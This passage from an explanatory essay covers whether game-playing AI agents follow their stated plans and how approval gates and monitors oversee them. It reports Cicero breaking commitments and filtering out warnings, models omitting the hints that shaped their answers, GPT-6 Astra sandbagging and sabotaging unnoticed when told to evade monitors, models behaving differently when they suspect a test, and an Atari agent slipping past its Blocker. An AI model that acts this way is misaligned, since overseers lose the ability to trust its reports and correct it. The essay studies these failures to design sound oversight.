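In the replies, Donald Hobson objected that you generally can't find out what an algorithm does without running it. Some of a program's choices may also depend on accidents of its training, and nobody could work those out from the principles of Go. Richard Ngo questioned whether "know" had a clear meaning here, and compared the task to writing down an athlete's instincts as statements. DanielFilan answered that statements such as "it's a good idea to do x in case y" would count. He thought success would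 take enormous effort, and would have been surprised if it took less than ten years of one person's work.

Another commenter, Nisan, suggested a more modest version, in which a system correctly explains any particular move or position when asked. That is closer to what an approval request needs, since the person decides on one plan at a time. They can also decide sensibly with only part of the explanation. For example, a player who needs the red key can object to losing it, even if the agent's preference for red comes from an estimate that nobody can put into words.

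## Agents that state their own plans, and whether they follow them

Some agents state their plans in words, so nobody has to decode them from a hidden state. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy, told other players in English what it was going to do. Language models that play games can write out their reasoning before each move, often including a plan. A designer who uses such an agent still has to check whether its moves follow the plan it states.

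### How Cicero turned orders into messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's, so players gain a lot by coordinating, but their agreements aren't binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that their agent Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games in an anonymous online league, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

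Cicero had a planner that chose the orders and a language model that wrote the messages. A turn went like this:

1. *Predicting.* The planner predicted the other players' orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. *Choosing.* It picked the best orders for Cicero in response to those predictions.
3. *Writing.* The language model received these orders, along with orders that would suit Cicero and that the recipient might plausibly give. It wrote a message to match. Bakhtin and colleagues call this set of orders the intent.
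4. *Filtering.* Other programs blocked messages that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or gave away too much.
5. *Replanning.* Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, it computed its intent again. At the end of the turn, it played the latest one.

To train the language model, the researchers needed messages paired with the orders the sender had in mind. The orders players eventually gave were a poor guide, because a player might have lied or changed their mind later. The researchers trained another model on conversations that seemed truthful, and used it to predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended at a given message. On a small test set, these predictions matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

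Experts judged Cicero's messages in 126 situations, before any filtering, and found 93% of them consistent with its plan. A version of the language model that saw the board but not the intended orders reached 83%, so most of the consistency was possible without knowing the plan. Giving the model the intended orders reduced the share of inconsistent messages from 17% to 7%, a drop of a little over half.

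The filter for contradictions caught 65% of contradictory messages. Another filter blocked messages that it estimated would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack. This let Cicero keep quiet where a human player might have lied. The same filter would do harm in an approval request, because the person who stands to lose from a plan most needs to hear about it.

Cicero's planner also covered only the current turn. When the language model needed intended orders for later turns, a model that imitated human players supplied them. A remark about next year's campaign therefore described what a person might do in Cicero's position rather than what Cicero planned to do. The intents contained no reasons either, and Bakhtin and colleagues say Cicero couldn't explain its actions in a controlled way. Any reason it gave had much the same status as the rationales from the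 Frogger experiment.

### Promises that expired

Suppose Cicero is playing Germany and tells England that its fleet will move to Sweden, which it intends to do. Then France writes something that makes an attack look likely, Cicero replans, and its best order is now to move the fleet to Denmark. Unless Cicero writes to England again, England will act on a message that is no longer true.

One part of the planner did favour keeping promises. Cicero chose the action a with the highest value of

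u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected value of the action, τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose it after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. People who have just promised to move to Sweden usually do so, which makes τ high for that move. But the weight is tiny. If a person would keep the promise half the time and move to Denmark one time in 200, the second term favours Sweden by 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. Any larger advantage in expected value would send the fleet to Denmark.

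In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often players broke promises like this. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers trained a parser to extract promised moves from the messages, and counted a broken commitment whenever a promised move was missing from the player's final orders. Their definition includes innocent changes of mind, which can still matter to the other player, since England may have planned its own moves around Sweden whatever Germany's motive was.

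| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke promises less often than people did, but the figures are rough. Only 51% of the cases the program flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If those error rates apply to Cicero's messages to people, the 53 flagged cases correspond to about 38 real ones (53 × 0.51 ÷ 0.71). The rates are also low because they count every message, including small talk. About half of the utterances in the human games the researchers used to train their parser contained no intended move, so the rate per promise is probably a good deal higher than the rate per message. The program also missed broken alliances because it checked only individual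 moves.

The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, though. They reported telling each other 45 lies, of which the recipients spotted five. A person who approves plans based on whether the agent seems honest would probably do no better, so a designer needs to compare what the agent says with the moves it makes.

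Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how often suggestions changed a player's plan, which is close to measuring how a person's answer affects an agent's plan. They recorded each player's intended moves before negotiation and counted a suggestion as successful if the player adopted a move that hadn't been among them. People's suggestions to Cicero succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions to other people. A conversation could change Cicero's plan, but only when its planner selected the new move. In an approval gate, a refusal would have to remove the plan from the options instead of serving as one more input to the planner.

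### A language model at the locked door

Cicero's design at least guaranteed that a plan existed and that the writer received it. A language model that plays a game by itself offers no such guarantee, because the same network writes the reasoning and picks the move. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's written reasoning relates to its moves in a version of DoorKey. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025.

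In their version, the model received the whole current 9-by-9 grid as text at each step, with coordinates, and was told whether it held the key. It then wrote its reasoning and gave one move (left, right, up or down). It picked up the key by walking onto it, and stayed where it was if it walked into a wall or the locked door. Every game had the same layout, with 39 squares to walk on and 142 possible situations. The researchers recorded 200 games, with 3,194 decisions in total.

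The model received no record of its earlier moves or reasoning, so if it wrote "first the key, then the door", it had to work out the plan again at the next step. A designer would have to include an approved plan in every later prompt for such an agent to keep to it.

### Measuring the gap between belief and action

A model can make a bad move because its beliefs about the situation are wrong, because its goals are wrong, or because it fails to act on its beliefs and goals. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate these causes. To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes on its hidden state to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each possible game state s. To estimate the model's goals, they used its actual moves to fit a value g(s) to each state, so that its usual moves led to states with higher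 values.

They then defined the belief-action gap of a move a as

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent makes move a in state s, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by the model's estimated beliefs. R is zero if the model made the move that was best by its own lights, even if its beliefs were wrong.

The researchers give an invented example in which the agent might be on any of nine squares. Moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. If it could find out which square it was on before choosing, it could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up. This difference is the value of perfect information, I, which measures how much expected value the agent loses by not knowing its square.

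The "before" figures below come from forcing the model to give a move immediately, without reasoning, and the "after" figures from the moves it made after reasoning. The last two columns cover only situations that the probes hadn't seen in training.

| Measure | Before, all decisions | After, all decisions | Before, new situations | After, new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
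| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, although the beliefs had become less precise. In new situations, the probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so the better fit doesn't seem to come from a more accurate representation of the grid. Perhaps the hidden state just before the answer mostly encodes the answer and no longer the board.

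The fall in R is somewhat uncertain. The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves in new situations after reasoning, but only 29.2% before it, and random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The values fitted before reasoning are therefore weak evidence of what the model wants. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 aren't quite on the same scale. However, when they repeated the calculation with different settings for how strictly moves should follow values, R still fell each time.

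Another experiment, on a grid with four rooms, supports the idea of a gap more directly. From the same hidden states, the method predicted the model's own moves 45.4% of the time, but when the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, it predicted those 96.0% of the time. The hidden states held enough information to work out a good move far more often than the model made one. Some of the difference must come from randomness, since partly random choices are harder to predict than a route planner's.

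The simplest cases are three moves in which a model tried to walk into a wall. They come from 13 decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, most of them chosen because something had gone wrong. When the researchers asked the model whether the square in that direction was a wall, it correctly said yes each time. They had to ask in a separate run, so the question may have made the model check something it hadn't checked when it chose the move. Three selected cases can't establish how common this is, but they show that a model's correct answer about a wall doesn't guarantee that it will act on that answer.

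### When the model makes up its mind

For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preference as it reasoned. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, added an ending that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the top answer never changed.

The model's forced answer typically settled 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the top answer had changed six times on average. The move the model would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the final quarter. In 753 of the decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence announcing the model's final choice. In nearly all of these, the forced answer had already settled, typically 523 tokens before that sentence (tokens are the pieces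 of words in which a language model reads and writes). The median length of a whole piece of reasoning was 1,480 tokens.

The model seldom changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about the board. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers also asked six questions about walls, the key and the door after each sentence. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. So a person who checked every statement about the grid could find no error and still approve a bad move.

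Asking for approval as soon as the forced answer looks settled could save time, but the answer may still change. The commitment point can only be identified afterwards, when no further change has followed. Even when one move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the top answer would change later. At the last point tested, the forced answer matched the actual move in every decision, which suggests taking the announcement from the end of the reasoning.

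A forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to stop at that point, but not that it had already decided, because the demand for an answer may itself produce one. Before any reasoning, for example, the model gave a probability of 0.66 to moving right in the situations where it later moved right, but only 0.14 to moving up in the situations where it later moved up. This looks more like a habit of answering "right" than an early plan. A stable answer also doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning was useless, since that reasoning may have included checks that could have changed the answer but didn't.

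### Changing the reasoning and changing the hidden state

Okcu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text influences the move by combining the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different move. They made 396 such pairs, cut the reasoning about 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through, and forced the model to answer from there. The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning, even though it was given the correct grid. The move that belonged to the reasoning had an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move that belonged to the grid.

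Researchers could get a similar effect by adding a single sentence in which the model seemed to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. They looked at 201 cases in which this suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the forced answer always switched to the suggested move. At 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the answer in 9.6% of cases, so the added sentence's content mattered, not just the interruption.

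Changing the hidden state worked much less well. The researchers intervened where a readout could detect how settled the model's choice was, on up to the last twelve tokens before the answer. They added a direction associated with a particular move, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing the hidden states of all twelve tokens with those from another piece of reasoning produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

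Part of the reason is probably that the model could work around the edit by using the grid and all its earlier reasoning, which were unchanged. Transplanted reasoning replaces most of that material and enters at the bottom of the network, so it affects every layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding one sentence is also a small change. But a sentence is in a form that the model has learned to use, while a direction found by researchers may accompany the choice without controlling it. In Sokoban, the researchers knew which square of the network's memory to change and changed it at every step. Here they had no direction known to work on this model, so the weak result doesn't show that the model ignores its hidden state. The model can't ignore that state, because the text affects the move only through it.

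Both kinds of experiment forced the model to answer immediately after the change. If it had kept reasoning, it might have noticed that the planted sentence was wrong. The results therefore show that the reasoning text strongly affects the model's answer at that point, but they don't show how often a planted sentence would change its final move.

This model's written reasoning influences its moves, which is mostly useful in an agent that asks permission. A person can learn about a move by reading the reasoning and may be able to change the move by editing it. For example, someone who refuses the red key could perhaps write "take the blue key instead" into the reasoning and have a fair chance of changing what the agent does. However, a mistaken sentence in the reasoning can also redirect the agent.

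### Reasons that lead nowhere and causes that go unstated

An agent's written reasoning can influence its move without determining it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues studied language models that reason correctly and then act differently, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that a model often picks the greedy action, which looks best right now, over the one that is best overall, even after working out a correct rationale. The chess network, which writes no text, did something similar when it found a winning sacrifice and then played a quiet move.

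Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in small models that answer questions about scientific papers. A model may correctly conclude that the answer is in another section, then repeat the search that has already failed. To fix this, they train the agent to draft a plan and then carry it out. But in the basic version of their reward, the draft earns credit if the final answer is right, weighted by the probability the model assigned to the draft's wording. This reward does not measure whether the agent followed the draft, so an agent could draft one plan, follow another and still be rewarded for a right answer.

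An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving out of its explanation something that influenced its choice. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives figures from an April 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers. They gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the two-key game, the prompt might include a remark that good players prefer blue. An agent could take the blue key because of this remark but write that it chose the key because it was closer.

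Judging explanations by whether they mention a hint may make them look less faithful than they are. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other tests of faithfulness. A person approving a plan might still want to know about the hint, since a wrong hint may lead to a bad plan. They can judge the steps on their merits only if the steps really led to the choice.

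Both models in the hint experiment are well over a year old, and GPT-OSS-20B is small, so the exact rates may not carry over to the best current models, but the direction of change isn't encouraging.

### Is reasoning text becoming less informative?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. This was reassuring, because a model that can't easily control its reasoning text can't easily keep a plan out of it either.

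Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better at controlling its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information into it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. It also stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which somebody had asked the model to hide something, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

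Given these results, the designer of a game-playing agent shouldn't assume that the agent's plan will still appear in the text if the agent has a reason to leave it out. The results don't show that an agent without such a reason would hide its plan.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI looked for causes of the trend. Their two indirect measures were how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text, and models with certain changes to their architecture, tend to reason better silently. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.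 A model that can find the key and the door without writing anything doesn't need to write down its real plan, whether or not it is hiding anything. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute drew a similar conclusion from its own testing.

More text doesn't always help the reader either. Exame describes a simulation by the same institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of records or explained the result, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had otherwise missed. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable. If so, someone approving a move should look at what the agent proposes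 to do before reading why.

### A test for stated plans

A designer has to test each agent in the game it will play, because neither fluent reasoning nor the type of model is enough to tell whether an agent will follow its stated plan. The experiments on Cicero and GPT-OSS-20B suggest a procedure, which would have five steps for a language model playing the two-key game.

1. *Record the plan.* Before the agent moves, it states the colour of the first key, the door it will open and its reason. A program saves this along with the state of the board. If the agent revises its plan, the program saves each version with the time, so that a broken plan can be told apart from an updated one. Because the model's choices are partly random, the tester should run each layout several times.

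2. *Compare the plan with the moves.* As with Cicero, a mismatch is a promised action that doesn't appear among the actions the agent took. A fixed format for keys and doors avoids the parsing errors that made half of the flagged cases in Diplomacy false. The tester also needs a baseline, such as a program that guesses the key from the board alone. Suppose the agent's statement is right in 95% of games and the guess is right in 80%. The statement then removes three quarters of the errors that the guess would make, since 5% remain out of 20%. If the guess is also right 95% of the time, the layouts are too easy to show anything.

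3. *Change the plan text.* The tester replaces "red" with "blue" in the agent's reasoning and lets it continue to its final move, instead of forcing an answer at once. In a second set of games, the tester makes a neutral change of about the same length. If the agent takes the blue key much more often after the first change than after the second, the text influences the move. An agent might also notice the change, write that red is better after all and take the red key. That shouldn't count as a mismatch, because its last stated plan agrees with what it did. A mismatch is a game in which the text still says blue at the end and the agent goes for red without comment.

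4. *Change the situation.* Before the agent states its plan, the tester changes something that might affect the choice, such as the distance to a key or a remark in the prompt about which colour is better. If this changes the agent's choice but its stated reason never mentions it, the tester records an unstated influence. In other games, the tester changes the board after the agent has stated its plan, for example by moving the red key behind a wall. The agent may well need a new plan, but it should announce the new plan before acting on it. Silently switching to blue is the failure that Cicero's replanning made possible.

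5. *Count the mismatches.* The tester should keep separate counts for broken plans, text that didn't affect the move, unstated influences and silent changes, because each calls for a different repair. A silent change might need only a rule that compares the current plan with the approved one, while text without influence means that the announcement is worth little however often it comes true.

A test needs many games to rule out a low rate of mismatches between an agent's stated plans and its actions. If a tester sees none in 300 independent games, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of games. Cicero broke commitments to people at a lower rate than that per message, but this still added up to a few broken commitments over a game with hundreds of messages.

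The tests should also look like ordinary play, because an agent that recognises a test might follow its stated plan more carefully there than elsewhere. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, such remarks appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding tool, Codex. Recording and comparing plans needs no special set-up, so a designer can keep doing both after the agent is in use, and can mix the altered boards with normal games.

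## Asking for approval: when to ask, and whether the person can judge

Even an agent that states its plans truthfully needs an approval gate, a rule that decides when it must stop and ask a person. The designer has to choose how much of the game each request covers and which plans are worth asking about. The gate protects the person only if that person can tell a good plan from a bad one.

### How much to approve at once

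OpenAI Five picks an action for each hero about 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A person who needed 0.8 seconds to check each action would spend about four and a half hours on one hero and 22 hours on the team. Most of that time would be wasted because, as OpenAI points out, a single order to move usually has little effect on the game.

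It would make more sense for the agent to ask for approval whenever its subgoal changes, and before any action it can't easily undo, than to ask once a minute. Asking every minute would mean 45 requests in a game. Each request could name a subgoal, such as the top tower, because Raiman and colleagues' decoders could forecast an attack up to about a minute ahead. But some minutes contain no new decision, while a single use of a town portal, which teleports a hero across the map, can change the course of the game.

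| Unit of approval | Requests in a 45-minute Dota 2 game | What the person can judge | What the person can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | About 20,000 per hero | Whether this action does obvious harm | What the action is for |
| One subgoal | About 45, at one a minute | Whether the objective is worth having | Harm done on the way to it |
| The whole plan | 1 | Whether the strategy is acceptable | Whatever the opponents force the agent to change |

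Chess is slower, and a game usually ends in fewer than 40 moves. Nearly every move matters, so a person could approve each one. But they couldn't judge many of the moves without hearing what the agent plans to do next. For example, AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 looked like a waste of time until the queen sacrifice several moves later.

Approving one action at a time also catches only some kinds of mistake. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes disasters that the agent can avoid at the last moment from those it can't. In Pong, a table-tennis game, an agent can keep its paddle out of a forbidden zone by moving up just before it gets there. But when the agent loses a point, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when nobody watching frame by frame would have seen a reason to object. A person has a better chance of catching this second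 kind of mistake if the agent describes its plan early.

Whatever the unit, the request should probably include the purpose of the action. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises a talk in which the researcher Been Kim described an experiment where people played a chef in a busy kitchen and received advice from a machine. Some of the advice named a goal ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce") and some was a bare instruction ("chop tomatoes"). When the researchers added errors, advice with a goal still helped the players, while bare instructions lost more of their value. These players were following advice rather than approving plans, but knowing the purpose should help with approval too, because someone who knows that the tomatoes are for the sauce can object that the sauce is already finished.

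### What an opponent's reply does to a plan

A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves. A plan for three of the agent's own moves includes two replies by the opponent, so there are about 35 × 35 = 1,225 possible sequences of replies. The person can't approve a continuation for each one, and their approval of the plan can't sensibly cover replies that nobody considered.

The agent could instead say which reply its plan depends on: "Knight to g6 and, if the pawn takes it, rook to h4. After any other reply I'll ask again." A program can enforce this in chess, because it only has to compare the opponent's move with the one in the request.

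The situation in Dota 2 changes constantly, so an approval that ended with every change would end at once. The request has to name the changes that would end the approval. In the second game against OG, the decoders stopped forecasting a continued attack when an enemy hero came to defend. If a person had approved that attack on the understanding that nobody was defending, the approval should have ended at that moment. But heroes who stand still under attack while waiting for new instructions may die. The person would therefore need to approve a fallback in advance, such as "if a defender arrives, we retreat", and the agent could then ask about its next objective from a safe place.

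### The value of asking

Asking takes time and attention, so the agent should ask only where the answer is likely to improve the result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is the case for a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once, propose the action to the person and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. For a game-playing agent, switching off corresponds to dropping the plan.

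Suppose a move is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the agent plays it without asking, the average result is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

A perfect judge approves the move when it is good and refuses it when it is bad, so asking yields

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

If the judge gives the wrong answer at a rate e, for good and bad moves alike, asking yields

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

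This drops to 1 when e is 6/13, or about 0.46. In this example, asking is worthwhile if the person does a little better than chance and waiting loses the agent no points. If waiting loses it 2 points, e has to be below 4/13, or about 0.31.

When the agent is surer of its move, the judge's error rate must be much lower for asking to help. With a 0.95 probability that the move is good, acting yields 8.5 and asking yields 9.5 − 10.5e, so asking a judge who is wrong one time in ten is slightly worse than acting. The same calculation would lead an agent that overestimates its moves to decide it shouldn't ask.

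It also helps to separate the judge's two kinds of mistake. If r is the share of good moves that the judge refuses and f the share of bad moves that the judge approves, asking in the first example yields

7 × (1 − r) − 6f

A person who approves everything has r = 0 and f = 1. The result is 1, the same as if the agent hadn't asked, and asking adds a delay.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect judge, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. They also model an imperfect judge who approves an action with probability

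1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable judge. With β at 10, this judge approves the good move 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and asking yields about 4.4. The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. That is probably too kind to people who judge game plans, since a beginner may find a winning queen sacrifice and a losing one equally reckless, however much depends on the answer.

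In this model the robot asks because its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences and it isn't sure what they are. An agent trained in DoorKey has no such uncertainty because it only pursues its reward. A designer can put the calculation in a separate program that controls the lock, so that the agent asks whether or not asking increases its reward. The program still needs figures like the 0.7 and the 0.3, which would probably come from the agent.

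Later work on the game mostly concerns how uncertain the robot should be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that a robot that is too uncertain would defer too often to be of much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only when it is uncertain about what they want, and warns against building such robots on models that ignore uncertainty.

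### Asking only when the agent is unsure

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system, KnowNo, that turns a language model's uncertainty into a rule for asking. They designed it for robots that receive ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Applied to the two-key game, it would work like this:

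1. *Options.* The model writes four possible next steps, such as "fetch the red key" and "fetch the blue key". The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. *Calibration.* Before the robot starts work, the researchers collect 400 example situations in which they know the right option, and record the probability that the model gave it each time. They choose a failure rate they can tolerate, say 15%. With 400 examples, they sort the recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the threshold, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up.
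3. *Decision.* In a new situation, the program keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options and asks them to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives red 0.70 and blue 0.25, the agent asks. If it gives red 0.92 and blue 0.05, the agent fetches the red key without asking.

This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the options kept will include the right one in at least 85% of new situations on average, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The researchers set the threshold slightly more cautiously than in this example, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they record the lowest probability that the model gave to any right step, so that the guarantee covers the whole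 task.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to the preferences of a simulated person, and the robot knew only some of these preferences. The target was 75% of tasks, and each of the two asking methods ran 50 trials:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| A simpler threshold without the guarantee | 72% | 72% | 100% |
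| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate. KnowNo needed fewer requests than the simpler method, but it still interrupted the person in 92% of trials. A worse model leads to more requests. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content. In another experiment, it still met a target success rate of 85%, but it asked in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the researchers' usual model.

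The guarantee depends on several assumptions: new situations come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, the text describes the surroundings correctly, the robot can do what it chose, and the person gives the right answer whenever the robot asks. Ren and colleagues list the last assumption as a limitation, and it leaves out most of the difficulty of judging a plan.

The first assumption may fail because a good opponent tries to steer the game into positions the agent hasn't seen. A guarantee that holds on average can also hide a rare kind of failure. Suppose another player needed the red key in only 5 of the 400 examples. When that happens again, the agent may give red a probability of 0.95, keep no other option and take the key without asking, so the person has no chance to catch the mistake.

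This approach therefore depends on whether the agent's confidence drops when its analysis is unreliable. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, finds that this question has been studied less in chess programs than in human players. It proposes comparing a program's confidence with the quality of its moves. One position from the earlier sections suggests that confidence can drop in this way. When the Leela network missed a checkmate because of a pawn on g2, it had no clear favourite and gave three moves, including the checkmate, more than 25% each. With a threshold of 0.2, it would have shown a person all three, and even a weak player might have picked the checkmate.

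### Blocking disasters in Atari games

A person can also watch an agent continuously and step in only to prevent a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues tried this with agents that were learning three Atari games from scratch. They defined the catastrophes in advance: entering a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

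For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and the Blocker took over with the game at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

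An agent can find a gap in an automatic gate without searching for one, as happened with an earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker. Agents in this game can score more by dying at the right time and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The agent had tried many things at random, and training reinforced whatever earned points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's training data, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

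The researchers also tested whether they could remove the gate once an agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. They blocked catastrophes at first, then stopped blocking them and only imposed large penalties. These agents continued to cause some catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agents forgot the penalty. An agent that hardly ever entered the forbidden zone was rarely penalized, and the probability it gave to the forbidden action could drift from one in a billion up to 0.3. An agent's good record under a gate is therefore a weak reason to remove the gate, at least while the agent is still learning.

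Saunders and colleagues estimated the labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the ratio of all observations to those that involve a catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about four and a half hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, with falls from ledges as the catastrophe, they estimated at least a year.

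A good agent takes more of a person's time to supervise than a bad one, because nearly all of that time is spent watching harmless play. One suggested remedy is to call the person only when the agent comes near danger or enters unfamiliar territory, such as a new room. The rule for calling them must never miss a new kind of danger, which is hard to ensure for dangers that nobody has thought of.

The overseers in these experiments didn't need any skill at the games, because the researchers had chosen catastrophes that anyone could see coming. Approving a plan is harder because the person has to foresee where it leads, often while understanding the game less well than the agent does.

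### Choosing between honest and lying advisers

*Deception Chess* informally tested whether a weak player can use advice from stronger players when some of them are lying. In the first game, Alex played against a computer with three advisers. Alex played at about 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Alex knew that two of the advisers wanted the computer to win, but not which two.

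Alex won the game. When it was over, Alex was 70% confident that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser.

Aphyer's plan was to gain Alex's trust with mostly good advice and betray it later. At move 21, the honest adviser wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer privately agreed but made up a worry that the queen would get trapped there, and Alex chose a different square. A chess engine later showed that the worry was justified, so Aphyer had accidentally prevented a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a pawn move that would have led to a simple win, but the others found it too suspicious.

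Alex concentrated on judging the moves and paid less attention to who was honest. Alex found it much easier to judge whether a suggested move was good than to think of a good one, and noticed that they were playing better than usual. This supports asking a person to approve plans, since the person only has to judge them.

This is weak support, though, because the computer played badly, and Aphyer believed that 15 more moves would probably have been enough to sabotage the game. The gap in strength was also small compared with the gap between an ordinary player and a modern chess engine.

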